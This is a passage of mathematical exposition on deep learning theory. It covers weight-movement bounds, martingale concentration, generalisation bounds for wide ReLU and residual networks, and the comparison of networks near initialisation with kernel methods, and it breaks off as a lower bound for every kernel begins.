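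The factor $1/\gamma^2$ can be avoided. Under the conditions of the proof, each step lowers the loss by at least $\frac{\eta}{2}\|\nabla F\|_F^2$, so applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality directly to the gradient norms bounds the distance by $\sqrt{2T\eta F_0}$. For a margin of 0.1, this removes a factor of 100.

The permitted time must also be long enough for the network to learn. Among the first $T$ steps, at least one must have $p_t$ no larger than order $\sqrt{F_0}/(\gamma^2\sqrt{T\eta m})$. Training for a time $T\eta$ of order $F_0/(\gamma^4\varepsilon^2m)$ is therefore enough to reach $p_t\le\varepsilon$ at some step, though not necessarily the last. In the bound of Frei and colleagues, the weights then move by at most order $F_0/(\gamma^4\varepsilon\sqrt m)$. A wider network needs less training time, so its weights move less, and the bound again shrinks as $1/\sqrt m$. But the bound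 now also depends on the target error, and an error ten times smaller requires a network a hundred times as wide to keep the bound the same.

The weights move less far when the loss falls at an intermediate speed. For convex losses with a bounded minimiser, Allen-Zhu, Li and Song prove that the training loss approaches its minimum at least as fast as $1/t$. Halving a remaining loss of $F$ then takes time at most proportional to $1/F$ and lowers the loss by $F/2$. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the distance the weights move during a halving is at most proportional to the square root of the time multiplied by the decrease in loss, so the same bound holds for every halving. The total distance therefore grows at most like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, which explains why their sufficient width for such losses grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ instead of a power of $1/\varepsilon$.

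### Distance to a comparator

In the proof for the three-layer network, adding up the step lengths would give far too large a bound on how far the weights move. The error is only guaranteed to fall to a positive level, so the gradients need not vanish. With $\tau_w=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, SGD takes about 250,000 steps at a learning rate of about 0.01. If a typical gradient has length $\sqrt\varepsilon=0.1$, the step lengths add up to 250, which is fifty times the radius $\tau_w$.

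Allen-Zhu and Li instead use $\Phi_t$, the squared distance to the comparator $(W^*,V^*)$ with each layer's part divided by twice its learning rate. As before in this proof, $W_t$ and $V_t$ are the changes from the starting weights. Adding up the progress inequality over $t$ steps gives

$$\Phi_t\;\le\;\Phi_0+\sum_{s<t}Z_s,\qquad Z_s=\tfrac12\|\mathrm{Err}_s\|^2-\tfrac14\|e_s\|^2,$$

where $e_s$ is again the network's error at step $s$ and $\mathrm{Err}_s$ the error term for the comparator's direction. The accuracy bound came from the same sum by dropping $\Phi_t$. Here $\Phi_t$ is the quantity of interest. If $\mathrm{Err}_s$ were always zero, the weights could never get further from the comparator than they were at the start, however long their path.

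#### Matched learning rates

The two layers have very different radii, so a bound on the sum $\Phi_t$ alone does not keep the layer with the smaller radius within it. For example, if $\tau_w=5$ and $\tau_v=0.1$, the comparator's changes $W^*$ and $V^*$ have norms of up to a tenth of these radii, 0.5 and 0.01. With equal learning rates, the bound $\Phi_t\le\Phi_0$ would still allow $V_t$ to be 0.5 away from $V^*$, far outside its radius.

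The ratio of learning rates that Allen-Zhu and Li use to offset the larger gradient for $V$ also solves this problem. It satisfies

$$\frac{\tau_w^2}{\eta_w}=\frac{\tau_v^2}{\eta_v}.$$

In the example, $\eta_v$ is $0.0004\,\eta_w$. Multiplying $\Phi_t$ by $2\eta_w/\tau_w^2$ now measures each layer's distance relative to its own radius:

$$\frac{2\eta_w}{\tau_w^2}\,\Phi_t=\frac{\|W_t-W^*\|_F^2}{\tau_w^2}+\frac{\|V_t-V^*\|_F^2}{\tau_v^2}.$$

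This quantity starts at 0.02 or less. As long as it stays below 0.81, each layer is within 0.9 radii of its comparator and hence within one radius of its starting point. It stays below 0.81 if the sum of the $Z_s$ is less than 0.79.

#### Martingales and Azuma's inequality

The expected value of $Z_s$, given everything before step $s$, is at most of order $\tau_v^4$. If the target error $\varepsilon$ is a large enough multiple of this, the expected values add up to only a small part of the allowance over all of training. But the actual values vary from example to example, so an unlucky run could move the weights too far from their starting values.

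The $Z_s$ are not independent, because each depends on the current weights and so on all the earlier examples. Martingales, which also appeared in the bounds on products of residual blocks, are designed for such sums. Formally, a sequence $M_0,M_1,\dots$ is a martingale if

$$\mathbb E[M_{t+1}\mid\text{history up to }t]=M_t .$$

A gambler's fortune in a fair game is a martingale, even if the gambler chooses each stake after seeing the earlier results. We also get a martingale if we subtract from each $Z_s$ its expected value given the past and add up the differences.

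Azuma's inequality says that a martingale with bounded steps is very unlikely to wander far. If $|M_s-M_{s-1}|\le c_s$ for every $s$, then for any $\lambda>0$

$$\Pr[M_t-M_0\ge\lambda]\;\le\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lambda^2}{2\sum_{s=1}^tc_s^2}\right).$$

After 10,000 fair bets of one unit each, a gambler could be 10,000 units ahead, but the probability of being at least 500 ahead is below $4\times10^{-6}$. When every step has the same bound $c$, the likely fluctuation after $t$ steps grows like $c\sqrt t$.

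Within the radii, $\mathrm{Err}_s$ and $e_s$ have lengths of at most order $\tau_w$. Allen-Zhu and Li give the fluctuation of the whole sum as $\tau_w\sqrt t$, up to logarithmic factors. However, $Z_s$ contains squares, which can be of order $\tau_w^2$, so Azuma's inequality only gives $\tau_w^2\sqrt t$. At the theorem's learning rate and number of steps, this weaker bound is too large to show that the weights stay within the radii when $\tau_w$ is large.

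A sharper martingale inequality repairs the step in the proof by using the average size of the terms as well as their maximum. A non-negative quantity with a small average is rarely large. With high probability, the sum of the $\|\mathrm{Err}_s\|^2$ exceeds twice the sum of their expected values by at most order $\tau_w^2\log^2m$, regardless of the number of SGD steps. A matching lower bound holds for the sum of the $\|e_s\|^2$. Multiplying by $2\eta_w/\tau_w^2$ gives an excess of order $\eta_w\log^2m$. A small learning rate keeps this well within the allowance, so the number of steps in the theorem is unchanged.

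The argument is still circular in one respect, because the bounds on $Z_s$ hold only while the weights are inside the radii, which is what it must prove. To fix this, we stop the sum at the first step that takes the weights outside the radii and add zeros from then on. The stopped sum is still a martingale because whether to stop depends only on the past. With high probability, it never becomes large enough for the weights to leave the radii, so they stay inside.

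### Which norm each step needs

Coupling uses the spectral norm because the inequality $\|W'h\|\le\|W'\|_2\|h\|$ bounds how far a weight change $W'$ can move a layer's pre-activations for a given input vector $h$. The ball of radius $\tau$ in spectral norm is much larger than the one in Frobenius norm, so a coupling result for the spectral ball covers more networks.

The progress of SGD calls for the Frobenius norm. Expanding the squared distance to the comparator after a step produces the inner product between the gradient and the direction to the comparator:

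$$\|W-\eta\nabla-W^*\|_F^2=\|W-W^*\|_F^2-2\eta\langle\nabla,\,W-W^*\rangle+\eta^2\|\nabla\|_F^2 .$$

The spectral norm has no such identity because it does not come from an inner product. The two parts of the proof are still compatible, because the spectral norm is never larger than the Frobenius norm. SGD therefore stays inside the Frobenius ball, which lies inside the spectral ball where coupling holds.

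Bounding a matrix's spectral norm by its Frobenius norm can overestimate it by a factor of up to $\sqrt m$, but the overestimate is much smaller for gradients. One example's gradient for a layer is the product of a column vector and a row vector, so its two norms are equal. The full gradient is a sum of $n$ such matrices, so its norms differ by a factor of at most $\sqrt n$, whatever the width.

Proofs for networks with one hidden layer can go further and bound the movement of each unit's weight vector. The input $x$ never changes there, so a unit's own weights alone decide whether it flips. Suppose that the output weights are $\pm1/\sqrt m$, and that gradient descent shrinks the squared loss by a factor of $1-\eta\lambda/2$ per step, where $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting Gram matrix. With $r$ for the vector of training errors, the gradient for any single unit has length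 at most $\sqrt n\,\|r\|/\sqrt m$. Summing the geometric series shows that no unit moves further than

$$\frac{4\sqrt n\,\|r_0\|}{\lambda\sqrt m},$$

where $r_0$ contains the errors at initialisation. With such a per-unit bound, the number of flips is proportional to the relative movement $\rho$ instead of $\rho^{2/3}$.

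## From training error to error on new data

The convergence theorems for a fixed training set hold even when the labels are coin flips, and no classifier predicts new coin flips correctly more than half the time. So a proof that training succeeds cannot by itself show that the network does well on new data.

Cao and Gu (2019), in *Generalization Error Bounds of Gradient Descent for Learning Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks*, combine a bound on the error of plain networks on new data with the gradient bound for well-separated inputs. The resulting bound is of order $\mathrm{poly}(n)/\sqrt n$, which does not fall as the number of examples $n$ grows. They call this natural because the gradient bound assumes nothing about the labels.

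A result about new data must also separate two sources of randomness, the starting weights and the examples. Allen-Zhu and Li's coupling lemma fixes an input and holds for most draws of the weights. To bound the population risk, we need a single draw of the weights for which the lemma holds on most inputs. If the lemma fails with probability $q$ over both draws, then for all but at most a fraction $\sqrt q$ of initialisations, it fails on at most a fraction $\sqrt q$ of inputs. With $q=2\times10^{-21}$, $\sqrt q$ is about $4.5\times10^{-11}$. We can then fix one of the remaining initialisations and treat only the examples as random.

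### One pass over fresh examples

When SGD draws a new example at every step, the weights $W_t$ depend only on the examples before step $t$. The example $(x_t,y_t)$ is independent of them, so

$$\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{loss}(W_t;x_t,y_t)\mid\text{earlier examples}\big]=\mathrm{risk}(W_t),$$

where $\mathrm{risk}(W_t)$ is the population risk at step $t$. Each example tests the network before the network trains on it. On a second pass through the same data this equality fails, because $W_t$ already depends on $x_t$.

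When Allen-Zhu and Li take expectations of their telescoping sum, each observed squared error $\|e_t\|^2$ becomes the expected squared error on a fresh input, $\mathrm{risk}_t=\mathbb E_x\|H(x)-\mathrm{out}_t(x)\|^2$. Because $\mathrm{out}_t$ depends on the earlier examples, the expectation also averages over runs of SGD. The average of $\mathrm{risk}_t$ over the steps then has a mean over runs of $O(\varepsilon)$. By Markov's inequality, at least 99% of runs have an average risk of at most 100 times this mean, so the average risk of a typical run is also $O(\varepsilon)$.

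The theorem promises more, a risk of $O(\varepsilon)$ with very high probability, and this requires concentration. Azuma's inequality is too weak here. With $\tau_w=5$, squared errors of up to 25 and $T=250{,}000$, it allows the average risk to exceed the average observed error by 0.15 at $q=0.01$, which is fifteen times the target $\varepsilon=0.01$. The sharper martingale inequality that keeps the weights inside their radii also works here. With high probability,

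$$\frac1T\sum_{t<T}\mathrm{risk}_t\;\le\;\frac2T\sum_{t<T}\|e_t\|^2+O\!\left(\frac{\tau_w^2\log^2m}{T}\right).$$

For $T=\tau_w^2/\varepsilon^2$, the last term is of order $\varepsilon^2\log^2m$, which is well below the target when $\varepsilon$ is small. In the written proof, Allen-Zhu and Li apply martingale concentration only to the distance from the comparator.

#### Runs that leave the ball

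The telescoping inequality holds only while the weights are inside their radii, but we cannot simply take the expectation over the runs that stay inside. Among those runs, $x_t$ no longer has exactly the distribution $\mathcal D$, because an unusual example at step $t$ might have pushed the weights out.

Stopping each run's sum at the first step where the weights are outside, as in the proof that they stay near initialisation, avoids this selection. If $S$ is that step, or $T$ if they never leave, then $x_t$ is still a fresh draw whenever we count it, and

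$$\mathbb E\sum_{t<S}\|e_t\|^2=\mathbb E\sum_{t<S}\mathrm{risk}_t .$$

The telescoping argument applies up to step $S$, because every earlier step starts inside the radii and the squared distance to the comparator at step $S$ is nonnegative. If a run escapes, the sum includes only the steps before the escape. With high probability, $S=T$ and the sum covers the whole run.

#### How many examples concentration needs

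For losses between 0 and 1, Azuma's inequality is enough. The differences $\mathrm{risk}(W_t)-\mathrm{loss}(W_t;x_t,y_t)$ have mean zero given the past and size at most 1. With probability at least $1-q$, their average over $T$ steps is therefore at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/q)}{T}}.$$

For $T=10{,}000$ and $q=0.01$, the margin is $\sqrt{2\times4.605/10{,}000}\approx0.03$. If the network misclassified 5% of the examples as they arrived, its average error rate on new data during training was at most about 8%. A version of the inequality that uses the fact that the losses lie in an interval of length 1 halves the margin to 0.015. Neither margin depends on the number of weights, because the argument doesn't require comparing different networks on the same example.

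### From online loss to a trained deep network

*Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Wide and Deep Neural Networks* (Cao and Gu, 2019) applies this idea to deep plain ReLU networks with all layers trained. SGD makes one pass over $n$ examples with labels $\pm1$, using the cross-entropy loss $\ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$. The algorithm then picks one of the $n$ weight settings from the run at random. This step, called online-to-batch conversion, turns a bound on the average over the run into a bound for a single network, at least on average over the random pick.

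The proof compares SGD with functions that are linear in the weights,

$$f(x)=f_{W^{(0)}}(x)+\langle\nabla_Wf_{W^{(0)}}(x),\,V\rangle,\qquad \|V_\ell\|_F\le\frac R{\sqrt m}\ \text{in every layer } \ell .$$

Let $\mathcal F_R$ be the set of these functions. If the width is at least $n^7\log(1/q)$ times a polynomial in $R$ and $L$, then with high probability the expected misclassification rate of the chosen network is at most

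$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F_R}\;\frac4n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell\big(y_if(x_i)\big)\;+\;O\!\left(\frac{LR}{\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/q)}n}\right).$$

A larger $R$ lets the linear functions fit the labels better, but it also makes the second term larger.

Near initialisation the network is almost linear in its weights, and the cross-entropy is convex in the output, so the loss is almost convex in the weights. The usual argument for convex losses then bounds the total loss of SGD by the total loss of any comparator plus two terms. The first is the squared distance to the comparator divided by the learning rate, and is of order $LR^2/(\eta m)$. The second comes from the squared gradients and is of order $\eta nLm$. With $\eta$ of order $R/(m\sqrt n)$, both are of order $LR\sqrt n$, or $LR/\sqrt n$ per example. The width $m$ cancels because the gradients grow like $\sqrt m$ while the distance shrinks like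 $1/\sqrt m$.

The width has a factor of $n^7$ because the network must be close to linear. Each step moves a layer by at most order $\eta\sqrt m$, so $n$ steps move it by at most $R\sqrt{n/m}$. Within a distance $\tau$, the linear approximation has an error of order $\tau^{4/3}\sqrt m$, ignoring depth and logarithms. Substituting the distance for $\tau$ gives $n^{2/3}m^{-1/6}$, which is below $1/\sqrt n$ only if $m\ge n^7$. For 10,000 examples, that is a width of $10^{28}$.

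Unlike the training theorems, this bound distinguishes real labels from random ones. Cao and Gu also state it in terms of the matrix $\Theta$, the neural tangent kernel on the training inputs at infinite width, divided by $m$. For a very wide network, the misclassification rate is at most of order

$$L\sqrt{\frac{y^\top\Theta^{-1}y}n},$$

up to logarithms and the concentration term. For the earlier Gram matrix with entries 1 and 0.9, the quantity under the root before dividing by $n$ is 1.05 if the two similar examples share a label and 20 if their labels are opposite.

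With coin-flip labels, the average of $y^\top\Theta^{-1}y$ is the trace of $\Theta^{-1}$. The diagonal entries of $\Theta$ are $(L+1)/2$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this trace is at least $2n/(L+1)$. So the expression is at least about $L\sqrt{2/(L+1)}$, which exceeds 1 for every $L\ge2$ and does not shrink as $n$ grows. If the labels follow a pattern that keeps $y^\top\Theta^{-1}y$ bounded, the expression falls like $1/\sqrt n$.

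### The Rademacher complexity of the ball

The fresh-sample argument does not cover training that reuses examples. The final weights then depend on every training example, so none of the examples is an independent test. For full-batch gradient descent on residual networks, Frei and colleagues instead prove uniform convergence, which means that training and population averages are close for all weights in the ball at once. This result plays the same role for the random examples as the coupling lemma does for the random starting weights.

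The size of the ball, as a set of functions, enters through its Rademacher complexity. For a class $\mathcal F$ of functions and random signs $\xi_i=\pm1$,

$$\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E\,\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\xi_i\,f(x_i).$$

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can match random $\pm1$ labels. A single function has complexity 0, because its correlation with the labels averages to zero. A class that can produce every pattern of $\pm1$ outputs on the $n$ inputs has complexity 1.

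As before, let $p(W)$ be the average wrong-label probability on the training set, and $p_{\mathcal D}(W)$ the same average over the whole distribution. A misclassified example has a wrong-label probability above ½, so the misclassification rate is at most $2p_{\mathcal D}(W)$. The probability also lies between 0 and 1 and changes no faster than the output. By a standard theorem, with probability at least $1-q$,

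$$|p(W)-p_{\mathcal D}(W)|\;\le\;2\,\mathfrak R_n+C\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/q)}n}$$

holds simultaneously for all weights in the class.

Theorem 3.6 of Frei and colleagues bounds the complexity of the ball in which every layer is within Frobenius distance $\tau\le1$ of its starting value. For branch scale $\theta=1/\Omega(L)$ and sufficient width,

$$\mathfrak R_n\;\le\;C\left(\tau^{4/3}\sqrt{m\log m}+\tau\sqrt{\frac mn}\right).$$

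All weights in the ball then satisfy

$$\Pr[\,yf_W(x)<0\,]\;\le\;2\,p(W)+C'\left(\tau^{4/3}\sqrt{m\log m}+\tau\sqrt{\frac mn}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/q)}n}\right).$$

In the proof, $f_W$ is the sum of the output at initialisation, a term linear in the weight change, and a remainder. The initial output is the same for every function in the class, so it contributes nothing.

For the linear part, the best weight change of length $\tau$ in a given layer points along the signed sum of gradients. Its contribution is

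$$\frac\tau n\;\mathbb E\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^n\xi_i\nabla f_{W^{(0)}}(x_i)\Big\|_F\;\le\;\frac\tau n\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla f_{W^{(0)}}(x_i)\|_F^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The cross terms vanish because the signs are independent. The output weights are $\pm1$, so the gradients for the first and last layers have length of order $\sqrt m$, and each of these layers contributes about $\tau\sqrt{m/n}$. The gradients for the residual blocks have an extra factor $\theta$, so all $L$ blocks together contribute a similar amount.

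The remainder is the linearisation error, which comes mainly from units that change sign. The output version of semi-smoothness bounds it by $\tau^{4/3}\sqrt{m\log m}$ for every input. More data does not reduce this term, because the proof covers the worst case, in which the remainders align with the random signs. Reducing it requires a smaller radius, which in turn requires a wider network.

Older bounds based on the norms of the weights give about $m\tau/\sqrt n$ in the same ball, as Cao and Gu calculate for plain networks. The linear part of the new bound is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt m$. Since $\tau$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$, the older bounds grow with the width, while the new one stays constant.

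### Balancing the terms

Gradient descent must travel far enough to make $p(W)$ small, but a larger ball has a higher complexity. By the movement bound, the weights can reach $p(W)\le\varepsilon$ within a radius $\tau$ of order $1/(\gamma^4\varepsilon\sqrt m)$, where $\gamma$ is the margin and logarithms are omitted. Substituting this radius gives two conditions:

$$\tau\sqrt{\frac mn}=\frac1{\gamma^4\varepsilon\sqrt n}\le\varepsilon\;\Longleftrightarrow\;n\ge\frac1{\gamma^8\varepsilon^4},$$

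$$\tau^{4/3}\sqrt m=\frac{1}{\gamma^{16/3}\varepsilon^{4/3}m^{1/6}}\le\varepsilon\;\Longleftrightarrow\;m\ge\frac1{\gamma^{32}\varepsilon^{14}} .$$

The training time is of order $1/(\gamma^4\varepsilon^2m)$ and the learning rate is of order $\gamma^4/m$, so the number of steps is of order $1/(\gamma^8\varepsilon^2)$. This gives Corollary 3.7 of Frei and colleagues, which requires a width of order $\varepsilon^{-14}$, $\varepsilon^{-4}$ examples and $\varepsilon^{-2}$ steps, each multiplied by powers of $1/\gamma$. The width must also grow with the input dimension. For a target error of 10%, the powers of $\varepsilon$ alone give $10^{14}$ units per layer, 10,000 examples and 100 steps. A margin $\gamma$ of 0.1 raises the number of examples to $10^{12}$ and the width to $10^{46}$.

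The guarantee applies to the step with the smallest $p(W)$. Finding that step requires no extra data, because $p(W)$ depends only on the training set and the bound holds for every network in the ball.

Part of the large number of examples required comes from the movement bound rather than from uniform convergence. The sharper movement bound, without the factor $1/\gamma^2$, reduces the number to $1/(\gamma^4\varepsilon^4)$. With a margin of 0.1 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the requirement falls from $10^{12}$ to $10^8$.

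The radius also grows like $1/\varepsilon$, which accounts for half of the exponent in $\varepsilon^{-4}$. Cao and Gu's one-pass result needs only about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ examples under the same margin assumption. Their comparator can stay at a distance $R/\sqrt m$ with $R$ almost independent of $\varepsilon$, because adding a constant to the margin multiplies the cross-entropy by a constant below 1. The width in that result is no better, since $n^7$ with $n=\varepsilon^{-2}$ is again $\varepsilon^{-14}$.

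### What depth costs

For plain networks trained by full-batch gradient descent, Cao and Gu obtain the same two terms with extra powers of depth:

$$L\,\tau\sqrt{\frac mn}+L^4\,\tau^{4/3}\sqrt{m\log m}.$$

Under the margin assumption, Cao and Gu show that on the order of $L^4\,4^L/(\gamma^2\varepsilon^4)$ examples suffice for a plain network. In the residual result, the number of examples depends on depth only logarithmically. Cao and Gu's exponents already rely on the sharper movement bound, so the fair comparison is with the residual bound that also uses it, $1/(\gamma^4\varepsilon^4)$. For ten layers and a margin of 0.1, the factors multiplying $\varepsilon^{-4}$ are about $10^{12}$ for the plain network and $10^4$ for the residual one.

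The exponential factor $4^L$ depends on how the margin assumption is stated. The assumption concerns random features of the raw input, meaning the outputs of a single random layer. In a plain network these features must pass through many more random layers, and the lower bound on the gradient halves at each. Cao and Gu also consider the case where the random features entering the last hidden layer can separate the data. The factor $4^L$ then disappears, and $L^4/(\gamma^2\varepsilon^4)$ examples are enough. Skip connections avoid this repeated halving of the bound because they carry the first layer's features directly to the last layer.

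Frei and colleagues see their result as explaining why residual networks are preferable. It shows that extra blocks do no harm. But at $\theta=1/L$ the gradient bound for each block is $L$ times smaller than for the first or last layer, so each block also moves about $L$ times less. Together, the changes in all the blocks affect the output only about $1/L$ as much as changes in the two outer layers can. The depth-logarithmic bound therefore describes a network whose residual blocks barely change during training, and it shows no benefit from depth.

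### The margin assumption

The margin assumption of Frei and colleagues is that some infinitely wide network of the form

$$f(x)=\mathbb E_u\big[c(u)\,\sigma(\langle u,x\rangle)\big],\qquad |c(u)|\le1,$$

satisfies $y\,f(x)\ge\gamma$ for every example the distribution can produce. Here the standard normal vector $u$ contains the input weights of a random hidden unit, and $c(u)$ is the unit's output weight.

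Suppose first that a plane through the origin separates the classes, so that $y\langle w,x\rangle\ge s$ for a unit vector $w$. Choose $c(u)=\mathrm{sign}\langle w,u\rangle$. Since $\sigma(z)=\tfrac12(z+|z|)$ and the $|z|$ term averages to zero, we get $f(x)=\langle w,x\rangle/\sqrt{2\pi}$. The margin is then at least $s/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx 0.4\,s$.

The assumption also allows some data that no linear classifier can separate. One example is the four points $(\pm1,\pm1)/\sqrt2$, each labelled by the product of the signs of its coordinates. Setting $c(u)=\mathrm{sign}(u_1u_2)$ gives $f(x)=\pm0.165$, with the correct sign at each point.

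The margin is at most $\mathbb E\,\sigma(\langle u,x\rangle)=1/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.4$, so even for the easiest data, $\gamma^{-8}$ is about 1,600 and $\gamma^{-32}$ is about $6\times10^{12}$. The assumption also means that a wide network with one hidden layer could classify the data, so the theorem does not cover problems that need depth.

Some assumption that links labels to inputs is unavoidable, and Rademacher complexity shows what changes without one. Suppose the ball contains, for every pattern of labels $\pm1$ on the $n$ inputs, a network whose outputs have the right sign and size at least 1. Its complexity is then at least 1. For widths well above $n^4$ the linearisation error is negligible at the relevant distance, so the bound on the complexity forces

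$$\tau\;\ge\;c\,\sqrt{\frac nm}$$

for some constant $c$. To memorise arbitrary labels, the weights must be free to move a distance that grows like $\sqrt n$. Under the margin assumption, the distance needed for a given $\varepsilon$ does not grow with $n$, apart from logarithms. Both distances are tiny in a very wide network, but only the second leaves the complexity small when there are many examples.

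Allen-Zhu and Li assume that the labels come from $F(x)+\alpha G(F(x))$, where $F$ and $G$ have bounded complexity. This assumption also limits the size of the comparator, and therefore the number of examples needed.

### When SGD misses the small-norm solution

Another explanation for good performance on new data is that training finds the simplest network that fits, meaning the one with the smallest weight norm. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this on a network with one hidden layer, $f_W(x)=a^\top\sigma(Wx)$. They trained $W$ and fixed the output weights $a$ at $\pm1/\sqrt m$. Each of the $d$ input coordinates is $\pm1/\sqrt d$ at random, and the label is the product of the signs of six particular coordinates.

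Good solutions with small norms exist for every $d\ge6$ and every even width from 200. To find them, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a network of width 200 on just the six relevant coordinates, then added zero weights for the others. For larger widths, they duplicated and rescaled the units. The resulting $W$ has a Frobenius norm of about $9.7\sqrt d$ and a mean squared error of at most 0.12. Allowing a norm of $13.8\sqrt d$ reduces the error to 0.011.

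SGD from random initialisation did not find anything comparable. With $d=40$ and 5,000 training examples, Allen-Zhu and Li searched over learning rates, strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and widths from 200 to 100,000. The best test error was 0.69, while a network that always outputs 0 has an error of 1. With $d=100$ and 50,000 examples, the best was 0.98. SGD did not reach a small training error and a small norm together in either case.

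For networks of norm at most $B$, the Rademacher complexity is at most $2B/\sqrt n$. With $B=9.7\sqrt d$, a number of examples proportional to $d$ makes this bound small, and Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that a minimal-norm solution would do well on new data. But the constant is large. At $d=40$ and $n=5{,}000$ the bound is still about 1.7, and reducing it to 0.1 takes roughly 1.5 million examples. The experiment therefore shows that SGD fails to find the small-norm solutions, but not how well a minimal-norm solution to 5,000 examples would perform.

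Norm-based explanations thus need a proof that training reaches a network of small norm. The results near initialisation provide one by bounding the distance that gradient descent travels. The experiment does not contradict these results, which guarantee a small error only when the data have a sufficient margin and the network is wide enough.

Wang and Ma (2022), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Deep Neural Networks Trained by SGD*, supply this missing link without requiring the weights to stay near their starting values. They study plain and convolutional ReLU networks with squared loss and bounded outputs. In these networks, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. For gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the norm of each layer therefore satisfies

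$$\frac{d}{dt}\|W_\ell\|_F^2=-\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f_W(x_i)-y_i\big)f_W(x_i)\;\le\;2\sqrt{2F}\,\big(C_y-\sqrt{2F}\big),$$

where $F$ is the average training loss and $C_y$ the largest absolute value of a label. Once the loss is near zero, the norm hardly grows. Adding up the right-hand side over training gives a quantity that Wang and Ma call the cumulative loss. If $C_y=1$ and $\sqrt{2F}=e^{-t}$, it never exceeds 1.

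Their bound on the gap between training and population loss falls like $1/\sqrt n$, but it includes a factor equal to the cumulative loss plus a constant, all raised to the power of half the number of layers. The bound is also weaker with SGD. For it to hold with 90% probability, the quantity raised to that power must be multiplied by 10, which multiplies the bound for a ten-layer network by $10^5$. The argument does not carry over directly to residual networks, because scaling the weights of one block changes the residual branch but not the skip connection.

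## Whether staying near initialisation reduces the network to a kernel method

A kernel method predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples,

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n c_i\,K(x_i,x).$$

The kernel $K$ does not depend on the labels, and training chooses only the coefficients $c_i$. Choosing them is usually a convex problem with a well-understood theory. If a wide network near initialisation does no more than a kernel method, the convergence proofs cover only networks as limited as kernels. This is largely true of the deep networks trained on a fixed data set. Allen-Zhu and Li's three-layer residual network is an exception, even though few of its units change sign.

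### When the network matches its tangent kernel

Allen-Zhu, Li and Song show that a plain ReLU network of finite width stays close to its linear approximation at the starting weights. Suppose the network has one output and standard normal output weights, and let $W'$ be the change in the trained weights, with spectral norm at most $\tau$ in every layer. For a fixed input $x$, with high probability, all such changes satisfy

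$$f_{W^{(0)}+W'}(x)=f_{W^{(0)}}(x)+\langle\nabla f_{W^{(0)}}(x),\,W'\rangle\pm\widetilde O\big(L^3\tau^{4/3}\sqrt m\big).$$

The gradient changes by at most a fraction $\widetilde O(L^3\tau^{1/3})$ of its length, and the values of the neural tangent kernel by at most a similar fraction.

Ignoring powers of $L$, the error in the output is small when $\tau$ is well below $m^{-3/8}$. Training moves the weights by about $m^{-1/2}$, times a factor that depends on the training set. At a width of $10^{12}$, $m^{-3/8}$ is $3.2\times10^{-5}$ and $m^{-1/2}$ is $10^{-6}$. With two layers and $\tau=10^{-6}$, ignoring constants and logarithms, the linear part can change the output by order 1, while the error is at most about 0.08.

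However, the movement bound from the training theorem, $n^3/(\delta\sqrt m)$, grows with the number of training examples $n$. At the width the theorem requires, $n^{24}L^{12}/\delta^8$, the error bound is still of order $L$. The network must be wider than that for this result to show that it is nearly linear.

Skip connections alone do not prevent the reduction to a kernel method. The linearisation error that Frei and colleagues derive for residual networks at branch scale $1/L$ has the same powers of $\tau$ and $m$, but lacks the factor $L^3$.

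To see why a linear approximation amounts to a kernel method, consider gradient descent on it. Every step adds a combination of the vectors $\nabla f_{W^{(0)}}(x_i)$ to the weights. After any number of steps, $W'=\sum_i c_i\nabla f_{W^{(0)}}(x_i)$, so the output for a new input changes by

$$\langle\nabla f_{W^{(0)}}(x),W'\rangle=\sum_{i=1}^n c_i\,K(x_i,x),$$

where $K$ is the neural tangent kernel. In a wide enough network, the real gradients stay close to these fixed vectors, so training follows nearly the same path.

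Allen-Zhu, Li and Song conclude that a network that stays near its initialisation does at least as well on new data as its tangent kernel. By the same argument, it does no better, apart from the effects of the approximation error and the network's random output at initialisation. Smaller starting weights can make that initial output negligible.

### Two trained layers in a row

In the three-layer residual network, leaving out the small contributions of the starting weights gives

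$$\mathrm{out}(x)\approx AD_1W(x,1)+AD_2V\big(AD_1W(x,1),\,1\big),$$

where $W$ and $V$ are again the changes that training makes. The second term contains the product of $V$ and $W$. With the patterns fixed, doubling both matrices quadruples this product, so the output is not linear in the two layers' weights jointly. The second layer's patterns also change as training changes its input $\mathrm{out}_1(x)$.

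A plain deep network also contains products of changes in different layers, but their effect on the output vanishes as the width $m$ grows. If two layers each change by $\tau$, the product of the changes alters the output by at most order $\sqrt m\,\tau^2$, which is $m^{-1/2}$ when $\tau=m^{-1/2}$. In the residual network, the output weights have size $1/\sqrt m$ instead of 1, so $W$ must have a norm of order 1 to affect the output. The product can then be as large as order $\tau_w\tau_v$ at any width.

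Linearising at the starting weights removes this product. $V$ then multiplies a vector close to $(0,1)$ for every $x$, so the second layer can add little more than a constant. This leaves essentially the tangent kernel of a network with one hidden layer.

Kernel methods might be able to learn everything a network learns, even when the network is not linear in its weights. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that the earlier three-layer network without skip connections also goes beyond its tangent kernel, but other kernels can learn the same functions more or less efficiently. They therefore prove a lower bound that covers every kernel.

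### A lower bound for every kernel

After rescaling, the inputs have entries $\pm1$. The first $d_1$ of the $d$ coordinates are independent fair coin flips, and the rest may have any distribution. Choose a set $S=\{i_1,\dots,i_k\}$ of $k\ge2$ of the first $d_1$ coordinates, and let output $r$ of the target be

$$H_r(x)=x_{i_r}+\alpha\prod_{j\in S}x_j .$$

The base signal consists of the $k$ chosen coordinates, and the composite signal is their product. There are $\binom{d_1}{k}$ possible sets $S$.

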